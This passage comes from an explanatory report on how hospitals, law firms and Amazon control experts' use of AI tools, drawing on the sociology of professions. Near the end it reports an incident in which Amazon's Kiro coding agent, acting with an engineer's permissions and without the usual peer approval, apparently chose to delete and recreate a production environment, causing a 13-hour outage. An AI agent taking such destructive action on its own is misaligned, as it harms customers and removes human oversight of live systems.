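# Expert autonomy and organisational control over the use of AI tools

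## What is at issue when an organisation decides how its experts use AI?

Doctors, engineers, lawyers and accountants now do part of their work with artificial intelligence programs that draft notes and contracts, write software, search the medical literature or suggest a diagnosis. Many work for a hospital, firm or company that usually has its own view of which programs are safe. It may forbid some, supply others or require staff to use them. The experts, who are trained to act on their own judgment, often disagree. The question is when the employer's rules prevent harm and when they stop the person best placed to notice a mistake from acting on it. This question comes up daily. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported a survey in which physicians' use of AI had risen sharply within a year. Many used it to review research and make clinical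 decisions, despite concerns about its accuracy.

A dispute in New Zealand illustrates most of the issues. A senior manager at Health New Zealand, the public health service, sent a memo to all mental health and addiction staff in the Rotorua Lakes district, warning that anyone who used free tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to write clinical notes would face disciplinary action. The Public Service Association, a trade union, replied in a public statement, *Threats Won’t Fix Health NZ’s AI Problem, Investment Will*. The union accepted that patient privacy is a serious obligation and that AI in health care needs careful regulation, but it objected to the threat. It argued that staff had turned to free tools because of their workload, and that the government had forced Health New Zealand to cut the teams that run its digital systems. It predicted that the threat would make staff afraid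 to ask questions and lead them to hide their use of the tools.

Health New Zealand endorses some AI scribes, which are programs that turn a conversation between clinician and patient into a draft note. According to eHealthNews.nz, a health technology news service, staff must get local approval, patients must consent, and only "enterprise-level" versions qualify, because free versions lack the same contractual guarantees and security standards. Both sides accepted AI-drafted notes and wanted to protect patients' data. They disagreed about how to do this, and about what should happen to a clinician who had already chosen a tool alone.

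### Professions, autonomy and control

A profession is an occupation whose members apply specialised knowledge to particular cases and largely control, through their own associations, who may join and what counts as competent work. *How Generative AI Fits into Knowledge Work*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, divides professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). The terms are medical but apply to other professions too. A litigator, for example, establishes the facts, works out how best to argue the case, and then represents the client in court. Inference draws on formal training and on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words.

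Earlier AI mostly affected diagnosis, such as the analysis of scans. According to the column, generative AI affects all three parts of the work. An employer that chooses the tool therefore influences experts' reasoning as well as their paperwork.

Professional autonomy is the freedom of trained experts to decide how to do their work, while answering mainly to their own profession. Discretion is the narrower freedom to choose within a rule or depart from it in a particular case. A doctor who may pick any of three AI scribes on a hospital's list has discretion, but less autonomy than before, because someone else chose the options. Organisational control is how an employer directs, checks and corrects what staff do, including through written rules, software settings, targets, reviews and discipline. Salaried professionals answer to both their employer and their profession, a tension that sociologists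 were studying long before AI.

### Five kinds of control

Bans are the most visible kind of control, and they differ in what they forbid. In June 2026 Israel's Health Ministry blocked external AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on computers connected to government hospital networks (Hadar, 2026, *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*). Health New Zealand's guidance also restricts data and purposes. Staff may not enter confidential patient or organisational information into unapproved tools, or use such tools for clinical decisions or personalised advice to patients (summarised in Digital Watch, *Health New Zealand issues guidance on use of generative AI*). A central rule that forbids or blocks a particular action, tool or kind of data is a binding limit. Binding limits enforced by software, like Israel's, work whether or not staff agree with them, at least on the employer's own machines.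 Others depend on staff remembering and obeying them.

When an organisation keeps a list of approved tools, anything not on the list is forbidden by default until someone has examined it. The examination may cover more than safety. In November 2025 two senior Amazon executives told staff in a memo that Kiro, the company's own AI coding assistant, was now its "recommended" tool, and that the company did not plan to support more outside tools. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Amazon had also marked Codex, a rival product from OpenAI, "Do Not Use" after an assessment of roughly six months. Engineers also faced restrictions on Claude Code, made by Anthropic. Yet Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, which summarises a Business Insider report, notes that Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, which gives it a commercial reason to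 want its staff to use it, so an outsider cannot tell from the list how much weight safety had.

Usage mandates instead require staff to use AI, often with a target or quota, so experts can no longer choose to work without it. Amazon also did this, setting a goal that 80 per cent of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week. A company can therefore tell its engineers to use AI while discouraging them from using the tool they prefer.

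Under a sign-off rule, a second and usually senior person must approve AI-assisted work before it takes effect. A law firm partner, for instance, might have to read every contract that a junior lawyer drafted with AI before the client receives it. Many arrangements resemble a sign-off rule but have no second reviewer. Canberra Health Services, for example, has selected an AI scribe called MedTalk AI. MacAndrew (2026), in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe*, reported that clinicians review, edit and approve each draft before it enters the medical record. The clinician was in the room and is a good judge of whether the note matches the conversation, but nobody else checks it. If a clinician approves a note unread at the end of a long shift, nobody else will know that the review didn't happen.

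The last kind of control sets out when an expert may reject a tool's advice, so it matters only for tools that give advice. MedTalk AI does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, so a doctor using it may need to correct its text but has no advice to reject. A program that warns against a combination of drugs does give advice. The hospital may let doctors dismiss the warning freely, ask them to type a reason, or install a hard stop, which blocks them from continuing until a set condition is met, such as a call to a pharmacist. The same warning can therefore be anything from a suggestion to an order, depending on the setting the hospital chooses.

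### Four responses

The most obvious option for experts is to comply, and they can still argue against a rule while following it. At Amazon, about 1,500 employees endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code in an internal forum thread. Some pointed out how awkward it was to sell the tool to customers through Amazon's cloud platform while being barred from using it themselves. Later in 2026, Amazon widened the choice of tools, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*, but maintained that its teams still mainly used Kiro.

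Staff can also follow every rule about an AI tool without thinking, and so miss its errors. The *Communications of the ACM* column cites studies in which workers who had high-quality AI help put in less effort, which one of the studies called "falling asleep at the wheel". This is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

An override is an expert's decision to reject a tool's advice and act otherwise, where the system allows it. Overrides are made openly and usually leave a record, which is useful whether the expert or the tool was right. If doctors dismiss the same warning nine times in ten, for example, the hospital can find out whether the problem lies with the warning or with the doctors.

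Workarounds are informal ways of getting work done that avoid a rule or obstacle in the official system. One physician at an Israeli hospital told Hadar's newspaper that he carries his own laptop everywhere because the hospital blocks so many websites, including his personal email. He uses chatbots on it, some of which he pays for himself, but says he does not use them for clinical diagnosis.

Unapproved use, also called shadow AI, means using AI tools at work without the employer's permission or against its rules. It overlaps with the workaround, but each can occur without the other. A doctor who types a patient's details into a chatbot on a phone because the hospital network blocks it is doing both. A doctor who uses the chatbot on a private laptop to prepare a lecture has also gone round the block, but may have broken no rule. If an employer's written policy forbids a free AI scribe but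 nothing blocks it, staff who use it without mentioning it are breaking the rules without needing a workaround.

Unapproved AI use is hard to manage because staff keep quiet about it, so the employer tends to learn of it late. Monument Health, which runs hospitals and clinics in South Dakota and Wyoming, discovered that one physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that the organisation then restricted access for everyone and that its chief information officer faced objections. As is common, the restriction came after use had spread, so staff lost a tool they already relied on, which helps explain their resentment.

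### What "safer" means

In this report, a rule makes work safer if it reduces errors that harm patients, clients or users, or reduces the exposure of confidential data. Exposure counts even if no one has yet been harmed. If a doctor pastes a record into a chatbot whose operator has no agreement with the hospital, the hospital no longer controls that record, even if no stranger ever reads it.

The two parts of the definition do not always go together. The Monument Health physician may have received sound answers about all of those patients, but the data still left the organisation's care. Conversely, a ban that keeps all data inside the organisation may also remove a second opinion that would have caught a missed diagnosis.

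Much of the argument for and against AI rules is about productivity, which is a separate matter from errors. Amazon's engineers argued that the limits on Claude Code disrupted their workflow and slowed development, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). The Israeli physician with the laptop said that AI had cut the time he needs for a presentation to a third, and for a research grant application to a tenth. A study of AI scribes at several sites, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* (EHR stands for electronic health record), also concerned productivity. Clinicians who adopted a scribe brought in about $167 a month more by seeing more patients, and spent no less time on records outside working hours. Time saved could make care safer if doctors spent it thinking, or less safe if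 they spent it seeing more patients, and the researchers left open how doctors use it.

Popularity is also a poor measure of an AI tool's value. ICT&health describes a study of 271 million questions that 952,008 American clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The researchers did not establish whether the answers were accurate, how often clinicians acted on them, or whether patients did better.

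### The case for central control

Each professional sees only their own cases. If an AI scribe invents a symptom in one note out of several hundred, a careful doctor corrects it, perhaps blames a noisy room, and moves on. A hospital that gathers corrections from 500 doctors can find that the fault recurs, say with patients who speak through an interpreter, and can either make the supplier fix it or withdraw the tool.

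The harm also falls on people who had no part in the choice, such as patients whose records leak through a chatbot. An attacker who enters through one computer can stop work on every ward, and an engineer whose AI-written change brings down a service cuts off its customers. Israel's ministry first issued its directive in March 2026, amid heightened cyber threats to the country's health system. Shahar Shelly, director of neurology at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, criticises the block but agreed that it prevents a direct attack through the hospital network.

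A central office can also demand security documents from a supplier, sign a contract and later audit whether the supplier keeps to it. A family doctor listening to a sales pitch is poorly placed to do any of this. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes a letter in which England's National Health Service warned doctors that several makers of note-taking software were approaching its organisations and that many had not met basic governance standards. Clinicians were still widely using non-compliant products, at a risk to clinical safety and data protection.

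All of this supports central control only to the extent that the control works. Shelly's main criticism is that a doctor who cannot reach a chatbot from a hospital computer will upload the patient's information from a phone, where nobody monitors it, and may still get bad medical advice. "A network-level block doesn't manage risk. It merely shifts it," he told Hadar. This goes further than his own analysis, because he says the block does stop one kind of attack. He also estimated that the block has almost no effect on physicians who want to use the tools. He is well placed to judge, but he did not measure this. His reasoning about leaks is hard to fault, though, because a block on the hospital's network cannot affect a device that never connects to it.

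### The case for discretion

People write rules in advance and cannot foresee every case, so experts have to interpret them. Health New Zealand, for example, bars the use of unapproved tools for clinical decisions. A doctor who wants to ask a literature service about recent trials in a rare disease, with a particular patient in the next room, has to judge on the spot whether that is reading or making a clinical decision. In the OpenEvidence study, 33.1 per cent of physicians' questions concerned treatment and patient management and 13.9 per cent concerned diagnosis, so a good deal of ordinary use is close to the boundary of such a rule.

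The expert also has information that never reaches the tool. An AI scribe that works from sound cannot record that a patient winced while saying the pain had gone. A dosing program works from the patient's record, which may not show that the patient stopped taking the tablets weeks ago, even if the doctor knows it. If the employer requires the doctor to follow the program anyway, the doctor cannot act on the information that shows its advice is wrong. If part of professional skill is tacit, as the *Communications of the ACM* column holds, experts cannot write all of it down, and no rule or program can fully contain it.

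This argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Years of practice help a doctor judge whether a suggested dose suits his patient, but they don't help him work out where a chatbot's operator stores what he types, which the hospital's security staff know more about. The argument also assumes that experts use their extra information well. The column reports that experienced professionals tend to ignore a machine's recommendations when they consider them too inaccurate. They might do so because their judgment is good or simply because they dislike the machine.

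## What did sociologists find about doctors, engineers and lawyers inside hierarchies?

From about 1960, sociologists interviewed and watched doctors in group practices, scientists in company laboratories and lawyers in large firms to learn how people who rely on their own judgment behave as employees. They wanted to know how well experts police one another when managers leave them alone, and which kinds of control experts will tolerate. Anyone writing rules about AI for such people needs answers to both questions.

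### Doctors

One can look for the cause of a doctor's bad work in the doctor's own faults, such as poor schooling or weak character, or in the doctor's position, meaning who sends the patients, who sees the results and who could object. The American sociologist Eliot Freidson described both approaches in his encyclopedia entry on physicians, under *Medical Personnel*, and built his career on studying the doctor's position.

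In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), Freidson argued that autonomy is what sets a profession apart. The state lets doctors decide what counts as good medical work and who may do it, and in exchange expects them to police one another, which Freidson doubted they did. He also described a "clinical mentality". Because practising doctors have to act and feel personally responsible for each patient, they come to trust their own cases more than general knowledge. Such doctors will probably judge an AI tool by the two or three times they saw it make a mistake.

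*Doctoring together* (1975), also by Freidson, is about a medical group whose members shared patients and records. The doctors regularly saw the results of one another's work, so they were about as well placed as doctors can be to correct one another, but they rarely did. They put most errors down to the uncertainty of medicine and thought the same thing could have happened to them. They blamed colleagues only for gross or repeated carelessness, and even then they usually just had a private word or quietly stopped referring patients to that colleague. Ending referrals protected the patients of the doctor who had noticed the problem, but other patients went on seeing the same colleague, and the management might never hear of it.

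The managers of such groups could enforce rules. Subscribers to a prepaid practice did not pay for each visit, so they asked for more, and many doctors coped by referring them elsewhere or giving them another appointment. In *Prepaid Group Practice and the New Demanding Patient*, Freidson reported that the administration's most firmly enforced rules concerned the contract that promised subscribers this service, perhaps because it had no choice. So the organisation controlled doctors more tightly when it owed something to outsiders than when one doctor would have had to judge another.

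AI rules seem to be following the same pattern. Health New Zealand is strict about contracts, security and where patient data may go. In Canberra, each clinician checks their own AI-drafted notes, with no second reader. Hospitals have outside obligations on data but mostly rely on each doctor's conscience for accuracy, an arrangement Freidson thought did not work very well. His evidence came from one kind of practice several decades ago, where doctors had only their impressions of a colleague to go on. A computer system can now count how often each clinician signs a draft without changing a word.

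The doctors in these groups worked among other doctors. In 1965 W. Richard Scott studied social workers in a public welfare agency, where administrators set the goals and supervisors checked the work. He called such a setting heteronomous, in contrast to an autonomous one such as a university, where professionals set the goals themselves. Most of the social workers accepted routine supervision. Those who identified most with the wider profession were more critical of it, but staff complained less when their own supervisor also had a professional outlook. The study covered only one agency, and social workers had less standing than doctors, but the result suggests that hospital staff will accept an AI rule more readily if a respected clinician issues and explains it than if the computing department issues the same rule.

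### Engineers and scientists

William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) was the standard account of the company scientist for many years. Kornhauser saw a built-in strain between science and business over goals, controls, rewards and influence, and described how companies eased it, for example with a separate career ladder that let scientists rise without becoming managers. *Attraction, Autonomy, and Reciprocity in the Scientist–Supervisor Relationship*, an article from the same period, described the evidence on how scientists and their supervisors dealt with each other as meagre, and cited the footnotes of Kornhauser's book as proof.

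Two decades later Lotte Bailyn, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied central research laboratories in the United States and Britain and came to doubt that the strain was about autonomy as such. Bailyn (1984), in *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab*, interviewed 16 professionals in depth at one laboratory and found only two who wanted the freedom of an academic scientist. At another, three out of 14 did. Most were happy for someone else to choose the problem, and some complained that nobody would. One said he could do a perfect job and still be a flop, because it had been the wrong job to do.

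Bailyn explained this by splitting autonomy in two. Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose which problem to work on. Operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to tackle an assigned problem within the available resources. The laboratories had these the wrong way round. They recruited from top universities with promises of open-ended research and gave newcomers little direction, because managers thought direction would offend professionals. Then, worried about getting useful results, they imposed approvals and sign-offs on how people did the work, which one employee told her was "the wrong place for controls".

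Bailyn tested the idea on 18 professionals at a consumer products company, who rated their own strategic and operational freedom on a scale up to nine. Of the ten for whom she had performance ratings, the five rated highest remembered starting their careers with little strategic freedom (3.1 on average) and much more operational freedom (5.8). The other five remembered starting with equal amounts of both (5.6). The interviews are better evidence than these scores. Bailyn rightly called such data "suggestive at best", since people who have done well may remember their early years differently.

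AI rules nearly always restrict operational autonomy. An approved list, a weekly usage target and a second signature all control how people work without changing who chooses the problems. By Bailyn's account, engineers mind this kind of control most. That fits the dispute at Amazon over coding assistants, where nobody seems to have been asking to choose the company's projects.

If a chemist in one of Bailyn's laboratories chose a clumsy method in 1984, it mainly hurt that chemist's own project. An engineer at a software company today who pastes confidential code into an outside service is also choosing a method, but one that puts the whole company at risk. Bailyn's distinction is a good guide to what engineers will resent, but it is less useful for deciding which methods an employer can safely leave to them.

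### Lawyers

Erwin Smigel interviewed lawyers at the big New York firms for *The Wall Street Lawyer* (1964) and found surprisingly few written rules. The firms controlled the work mainly by selecting and training the lawyers who did it. They hired from a handful of law schools and put new lawyers through years of supervised work for partners. Because few became partners, juniors had a strong reason to learn how the firm liked things done. Courts and bar associations supplied many of the formal rules.

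Robert Nelson's *Partners with Power* (1988), a study of large Chicago law firms, found that power belonged to the partners who brought in and kept the big clients. These partners had much more freedom than the lawyers beneath them. Lawyers also valued independence from clients more in principle than they exercised it in practice. Calling a firm autonomous can therefore mislead, because the senior partners' autonomy partly consists of their control over everyone else.

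This system does not need a rule for every occasion, because a junior who is unsure asks a partner, and a partner who reads the draft notices what is wrong with it. It depends on the partner having once done the junior's job and knowing it better than the junior does, which was a reasonable assumption in 1964. When the junior uses an AI tool, the junior may well know more than the partner about how the draft was produced and where the tool tends to make mistakes.

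### Does autonomy protect clients or the profession?

The usual defence of professional autonomy is that clients cannot judge the work themselves. A patient cannot tell whether an operation was necessary, and a manager without medical training can do little better. Only other doctors can judge, so society leaves the judgement to them and relies on their training, ethics and reputation among colleagues to keep them honest.

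Freidson's finding about silent colleagues challenges the weakest part of this argument. If doctors who see poor work mostly say nothing, patients have given up outside supervision and received little in return. Other sociologists went further. *Theories at the Crossroads*, a review of the debate about medicine as a profession, cites Julius Roth's 1974 complaint that the supposed hallmarks of a profession were largely unproven claims that professionals made to win control and autonomy. Roth thought that scholars who listed these hallmarks were repeating the professions' own advertising.

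*The Changing Character of the Medical Profession* links the dominance that Freidson had criticised to doctors' tendency to practise where they liked, which left some places short of them. The sociologist Howard Becker, writing about Freidson in *The Lay Referral System*, pointed out that the doctor knows what is wrong and what to do about it, and the patient has to go along. Freidson saw that what a doctor prescribes may then reflect obligations to colleagues or a hospital as well as the wish to cure.

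Thirty years after his attack on medicine, Freidson defended the professions in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001). He compared three ways of organising work. In a market, customers decide what they want and what they will pay. In a bureaucracy, managers decide. Under professionalism, the people who do the work control it, which is possible only if training and licences keep others out. He had come to think that this monopoly was worth its drawbacks, because specialised knowledge needs a place where people develop it for its own sake, and someone must be able to tell an employer or a paying customer that what they want is wrong. He thought that market pressure and managerial control were weakening this independence.

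Freidson's later book does not withdraw his earlier findings. He could believe both that doctors police one another badly and that the alternatives are worse, and this seems the sensible position on AI. The people who would take over the choice of tool have interests too. Amazon sells the coding assistant that it wants its own engineers to use, and a hospital manager may care more about the number of patients seen than about the quality of the notes. But Freidson relied mostly on reasoning to conclude that the alternatives are worse. He was most persuasive about conflicts between a client's good and an employer's revenue. He is much less help on data security, where a medical licence does not make someone an expert.

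More recent writers mostly no longer treat professional and managerial control as rivals, since most experts now work under both. Boyd (1998), in *Bureaucratic authority in the "company of equals"*, listened to recordings of telephone reviews in which doctors had to negotiate their treatment decisions with a reviewer, so that organisational control took the form of a conversation between colleagues. Mirko Noordegraaf suggested in 2020 that professions are giving up their protective boundaries altogether and becoming "connective", earning trust through their dealings with clients and other occupations. Faulconbridge, Henriksen and Seabrooke (2021), in *How Professional Actions Connect and Protect*, disagreed that professions are moving in this direction. In English accounting and law firms that were adopting AI, Faulconbridge saw professionals cooperate with new occupations partly to defend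 the core of their own work, which he called "protective connectedness".

### Enabling and coercive rules

None of this explains why the same professional will gladly follow one written procedure and dodge another. Studies of written rules had produced contradictory results. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more rules went with more stress and absence and less innovation. But among technical professionals, rules reduced alienation because people knew what others expected of them, and one study found that physicians were more satisfied where their work was more formal. Adler and Borys (1996) reviewed these studies in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* and thought that researchers had been measuring how many rules there were when they should have asked what kind.

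Adler and Borys took their idea from machine design. In the 1970s, Xerox's photocopiers became so complicated that people left paper jams for someone else to clear. Xerox could not build a foolproof copier, so it redesigned its machines to let ordinary users see what was going on inside and clear the jam themselves. Adler and Borys thought that managers could design procedures in the same spirit. Enabling rules help competent people do the work and recover when something goes wrong. Managers use coercive rules to extract effort and compliance from people they do not trust. Adler and Borys named four features that distinguish the two kinds of rule. Health New Zealand's rule that staff must not put confidential patient information into unapproved AI tools shows how each feature would work.

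Repair means that the people doing the work can fix breakdowns themselves. Adler and Borys describe a company certified under ISO 9000, an international quality standard, where engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts. Any departure made a worker look guilty, and covert workarounds became common. At NUMMI, a California car plant that used Toyota's methods, a departure from the standard method meant that either the worker needed more training or the method needed changing. A doctor might realise at the end of a shift that she has pasted a patient's name into a free chatbot. If the rule comes only with a threat of discipline, she will probably keep quiet, as the New Zealand union predicted, and the hospital will lose time in which it might have got the text deleted. Under an enabling version of the rule, she has a number to ring, and her call also prompts someone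 to ask why she needed the chatbot.

Internal transparency requires that the people who follow a rule understand the reasoning behind it. Workers in the ISO 9000 company received instructions, but only the engineers knew the reasons. In another organisation, the product development manual included the best documents from past projects, and teams competed to get their work into the next edition. A doctor who is told only not to enter confidential information has to guess what the ban covers. If she were also told the reason, the missing contractual guarantees, she could work out that deleting the name is not enough when the disease is so rare that it identifies the patient. She could also see that a general question about a drug raises no such problem. A few worked examples from real clinics would help more than another paragraph of definitions.

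Global transparency concerns the wider system around the rule. Adler and Borys describe companies where employees who submit a suggestion never learn who will assess it, by what standard, or why it was rejected. NUMMI, by contrast, explained the whole process to everyone and let employees track their own suggestions. An approved list of AI tools raises the same issue. A clinician who wants a tool added should be able to find out who reviews the request, what they look for and how far they have got. Without this information, the clinician cannot easily tell whether a refusal was justified or whether a long silence means the request was refused.

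Flexibility is about who may depart from the procedure. Under a coercive manual, only a supervisor can authorise skipping a step. Adler and Borys describe engineers who, under time pressure, secretly skipped parts of a long procedure for making small changes to a product. A task force found that some of the steps were unnecessary in some cases. The new procedure offered four routes, with guidance on choosing between them, so that engineers could take the short one openly. If nobody had investigated, the skipping might have spread to steps that mattered. A hospital could sort uses of AI similarly. A literature question that involves no patient would need no permission, text with identifying details removed could go to a fairly wide range of tools, and a full record could go only to a program under contract.

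This last feature fits data rules less well than the other three. At NUMMI a bad method showed up on the production line and the team could change it the next day. Nobody can call back a leaked medical record, so no doctor, however experienced, should be allowed to put a full record into a free chatbot. A rule can be completely rigid on that point and still be enabling in its other features.

A rule's design does not determine how managers will use it. At one company that Adler and Borys studied, a system for tracking engineering changes was supposed to make the process visible to everyone. Within months, some managers were using it to pressure their own engineers and embarrass rival departments, until a senior manager insisted that such procedures were "tools, not weapons". Managers could easily misuse a count of how many developers use AI each week, of the kind Amazon kept, in the same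 way. Adler and Borys also report a study of the police in which managers' flexibility in interpreting formal rules strongly predicted officers' exhaustion, while the number of rules had little to do with it.

Adler and Borys admit that their theory depends on staff and employer wanting broadly the same thing. If they do not, enabling rules are not possible. Marxist critics reply that in a capitalist firm the two sides never want the same thing for long. Adler later moved some way towards this view in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy: From Weber via Gouldner to Marx*. Doctors and hospitals both want patients' records kept safe, so an enabling rule on what data can go into AI tools looks feasible. But an engineer who suspects that a target for AI use is the first step towards a smaller team has no such common ground with the person who set it.

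Adler and Borys set out to explain how employees feel about rules, and most of the studies they reviewed measured satisfaction, stress or commitment. They did not test whether enabling rules also prevent more errors, though this is plausible because managers can fix the problems that people report.

### When machine learning reached the professional firms

The best recent evidence on AI in such settings is *Accommodating Machine Learning Algorithms in Professional Service Firms* (Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, 2024), a study of 11 accounting firms and 19 law firms in England between 2018 and 2020. It draws on about 80 interviews with partners, junior staff and technical specialists. The law firms used programs such as Kira and Luminance, which learn from documents that lawyers have labelled and pick out the important clauses from thousands of contracts. The accounting firms used programs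 that went through a client's transactions and flagged the risky ones. Junior staff used to do this work by hand, and in audits they usually checked only a sample of transactions.

Partners still had the control that Smigel and Nelson described. They own these firms and can block changes they dislike, so anyone who wanted to bring in a tool had to persuade them. The firms moved slowly, through working groups, and partners made the final decision. They agreed fairly readily. The researchers think this was because the programs took over work that juniors did and partners already found dull, such as reading hundreds of pages of leases, so partners could easily decide that it had never been central to being a lawyer. Juniors now checked the programs' output and helped to train them. A new group, the "technologists", installed and ran the software and did not bill clients. Most firms had two to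 five of them, and the largest had 15. Partners insisted that they remained in charge of the technologists.

Faulconbridge and colleagues call the partners' sense of control potentially misleading. The technologists understood how the programs reached their results and the partners often did not, so the technologists' choices shaped the work in ways that partners could not always follow. The older model of the law firm begins to fail here, because it relied on senior people being able to do, and so check, their juniors' work. According to the 2021 essay by Faulconbridge and colleagues, some firms have made technologists partners. Technologists have no licence and no traditional professional body, but in these firms they have joined the group that, in Freidson's scheme, is supposed to judge itself.

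The professionals also tended to overlook what the programs were deciding. An audit manager said that informed people, not the technology, still drew the conclusions. They did, but the program had already selected the transactions anyone would look at. If a program misses a clause in one of 400 leases, the partner who reads the summary sees nothing wrong, because the summary leaves the clause out. Supporters pointed to trials and asked whether a room full of paralegals would make no mistakes. That is a fair question, and some of those interviewed thought the programs were at least as accurate as junior lawyers. But comparing the total number of mistakes does not show whether the program makes the same ones as the paralegals or ones that nobody in the firm has learned to look for.

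*Get nothing wrong* (Dubois, Faulconbridge and colleagues, 2022), a paper on law and justice, compares two American studies. Police in Los Angeles came to rely on a program's risk scores to decide which areas to watch, which shifted some of their discretion to the software and its developers. Judges who received risk scores for defendants often ignored them. Rank may explain the difference, as Scott would have expected, since a judge answers to hardly anyone while a patrol officer answers to a chain of command. However, two studies of different programs cannot establish this.

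The English firms divided the work so that software found the relevant material and people interpreted it and gave the advice. None used the features that recommended a course of action, because they thought them too risky. Generative AI has made that division less clear. *How professionals adapt to artificial intelligence*, by Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring, notes that by 2023 lawyers at Allen & Overy were using a chatbot to help prepare advice for clients. Partners could welcome the earlier programs because these didn't do the work that partners valued and did themselves. A program that drafts the advice does that work, and the partner who signs the letter has to decide how much of the thinking to redo.

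## How do companies, hospitals, law firms and AI laboratories control AI use now?

In the English law firms that Faulconbridge and colleagues studied, partners had to agree before the firm adopted an AI program. But any lawyer with a web browser could start using a chatbot without that agreement. Many employers have therefore had to write rules for tools that their staff already use. Employers differ in who writes the rules, how they enforce them, and how an expert can get an exception.

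### A law firm: access on request

Hill Dickinson is an English commercial law firm with about 200 partners and more than a thousand staff. According to BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use*, its chief technology officer emailed all staff in early 2025 to say that the firm had detected more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in seven days, almost 50,000 on the writing assistant Grammarly, and more than 3,000 on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that Australia had recently banned from government devices. Much of this use broke the firm's AI policy. After that, staff had to request access to the tools.

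The firm denied that this was a ban, and the dates partly support that. The Law Gazette reported that the policy dated from September 2024 and already restricted access until a colleague had approved the proposed use. The rule was therefore about five months old when the email went out, but the websites had stayed open, and many staff had ignored the rule or never taken it in.

The policy requires lawyers to have an approved case for using a tool, not to upload client information, and to check the accuracy of the output. The firm can enforce the first rule by blocking websites. It can partly enforce the second by monitoring uploads, but a lawyer can still paste a contract clause into the chat window. It relies entirely on lawyers to follow the third. The email warned of a rise in file uploads, while Legal Futures' *Law firm plays down BBC story on restricting AI use* reported a belief that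 no client or internal files had left the firm during the monitored period. Both may be right, since the uploaded files could have been published judgments or other public documents.

The traffic figures are less alarming than they sound. The legal press took the hits to be prompts, many of them typed in a single sitting. Spread evenly over a thousand people, 32,000 prompts is about six per person per working day. A few enthusiasts may well have typed most of them, but the firm's totals don't show whether they did.

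A spokesperson for the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, told BBC News that "the answer cannot be for organisations to outlaw the use of AI", because staff would then use it "under the radar". Hill Dickinson had not banned AI and had already granted some requests to use it. But the reports do not give the number of requests or refusals, or the waiting time, which probably matters most. A solicitor will put up with having to ask if the answer comes the same afternoon, but will be tempted to use AI on a personal phone if it takes three weeks and the client wants the draft on Friday.

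### A health service: conditions for the product

Hill Dickinson could block a website for everyone because it runs its own network. NHS England, which oversees the National Health Service in England, cannot do the same. Separate trusts run the hospitals, most family doctors work in practices that are small businesses, and these trusts and practices can all buy software. When AI scribes began to spread, NHS England wrote conditions for using them and left each organisation to meet those conditions.

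Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on "ambient scribing" products, the supplier has to meet national standards for clinical safety and data protection. A product that summarises the consultation as well as transcribing it will probably also count as a medical device, which the supplier must register. The hospital or practice has to carry out its own safety and data protection assessments before anyone uses the product with patients, and the clinician has to check the output. The extra condition on summaries makes sense because a summary omits parts of the conversation, and a doctor can spot a wrong word in a draft more easily than a missing remark.

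Less than two months later, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer sent out the letter warning that clinicians were still widely using non-compliant products. The guidance had not had long to work, so the letter is poor evidence that it failed, but it does show the limits of relying on guidance. NHS England could tell a practice to stop using a scribe that its doctors liked, and that it had signed up for before anyone mentioned safety standards, but had no way of switching the product off.

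These conditions apply to products and organisations, so a doctor who prefers a non-compliant scribe cannot expect a personal exemption. She has to persuade her practice to assess the product, and the supplier has to meet the standards. This is slow, and a small practice may have nobody who can do a clinical safety assessment. But one approval covers every doctor in the practice, and the next practice can reuse the supplier's paperwork.

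Other health systems have put the burden on different people. The Israeli ministry blocked chatbots on hospital computers, so its technicians handle enforcement and the doctors have no decision to make. The Rotorua memo put the burden on individual clinicians by threatening them with discipline. Of the three approaches, only the English one puts much pressure on the companies that sell the tools, which are the only ones that can fix a badly designed product.

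### Amazon: a recommended tool, a target and a reversal

Amazon changed its rules on AI use several times within a year. Much of what outsiders know comes from internal messages that journalists obtained, and the company has disputed part of the reporting in two public statements.

In July 2025 Amazon released Kiro, an AI agent that can carry out a series of actions by itself, including changes to running systems. Amazon's November 2025 memo made Kiro the recommended tool but let engineers keep the outside tools they already had. According to TechRepublic, engineers needed approval to use Claude Code for production work, meaning code that runs in live products. LexisNexis noted that Amazon was steering engineers away from a tool made by Anthropic, a company in which it had invested about $8 billion.

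The goal that 80 per cent of developers use AI for coding every week was in force at the same time. It applied to developers as a group, so an individual engineer could in principle go without AI without breaking any rule. Neither the goal nor the memo covered what an AI tool could do once an engineer had started it.

#### The December interruption

In mid-December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report from the following February, in which four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed the AI coding tool Kiro to make certain changes, and that it had opted to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, an AI news site, also citing the Financial Times, reports that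 Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required for such changes.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a badly configured role that gave too much access, but it did not deny that Kiro had made the change. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false". It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

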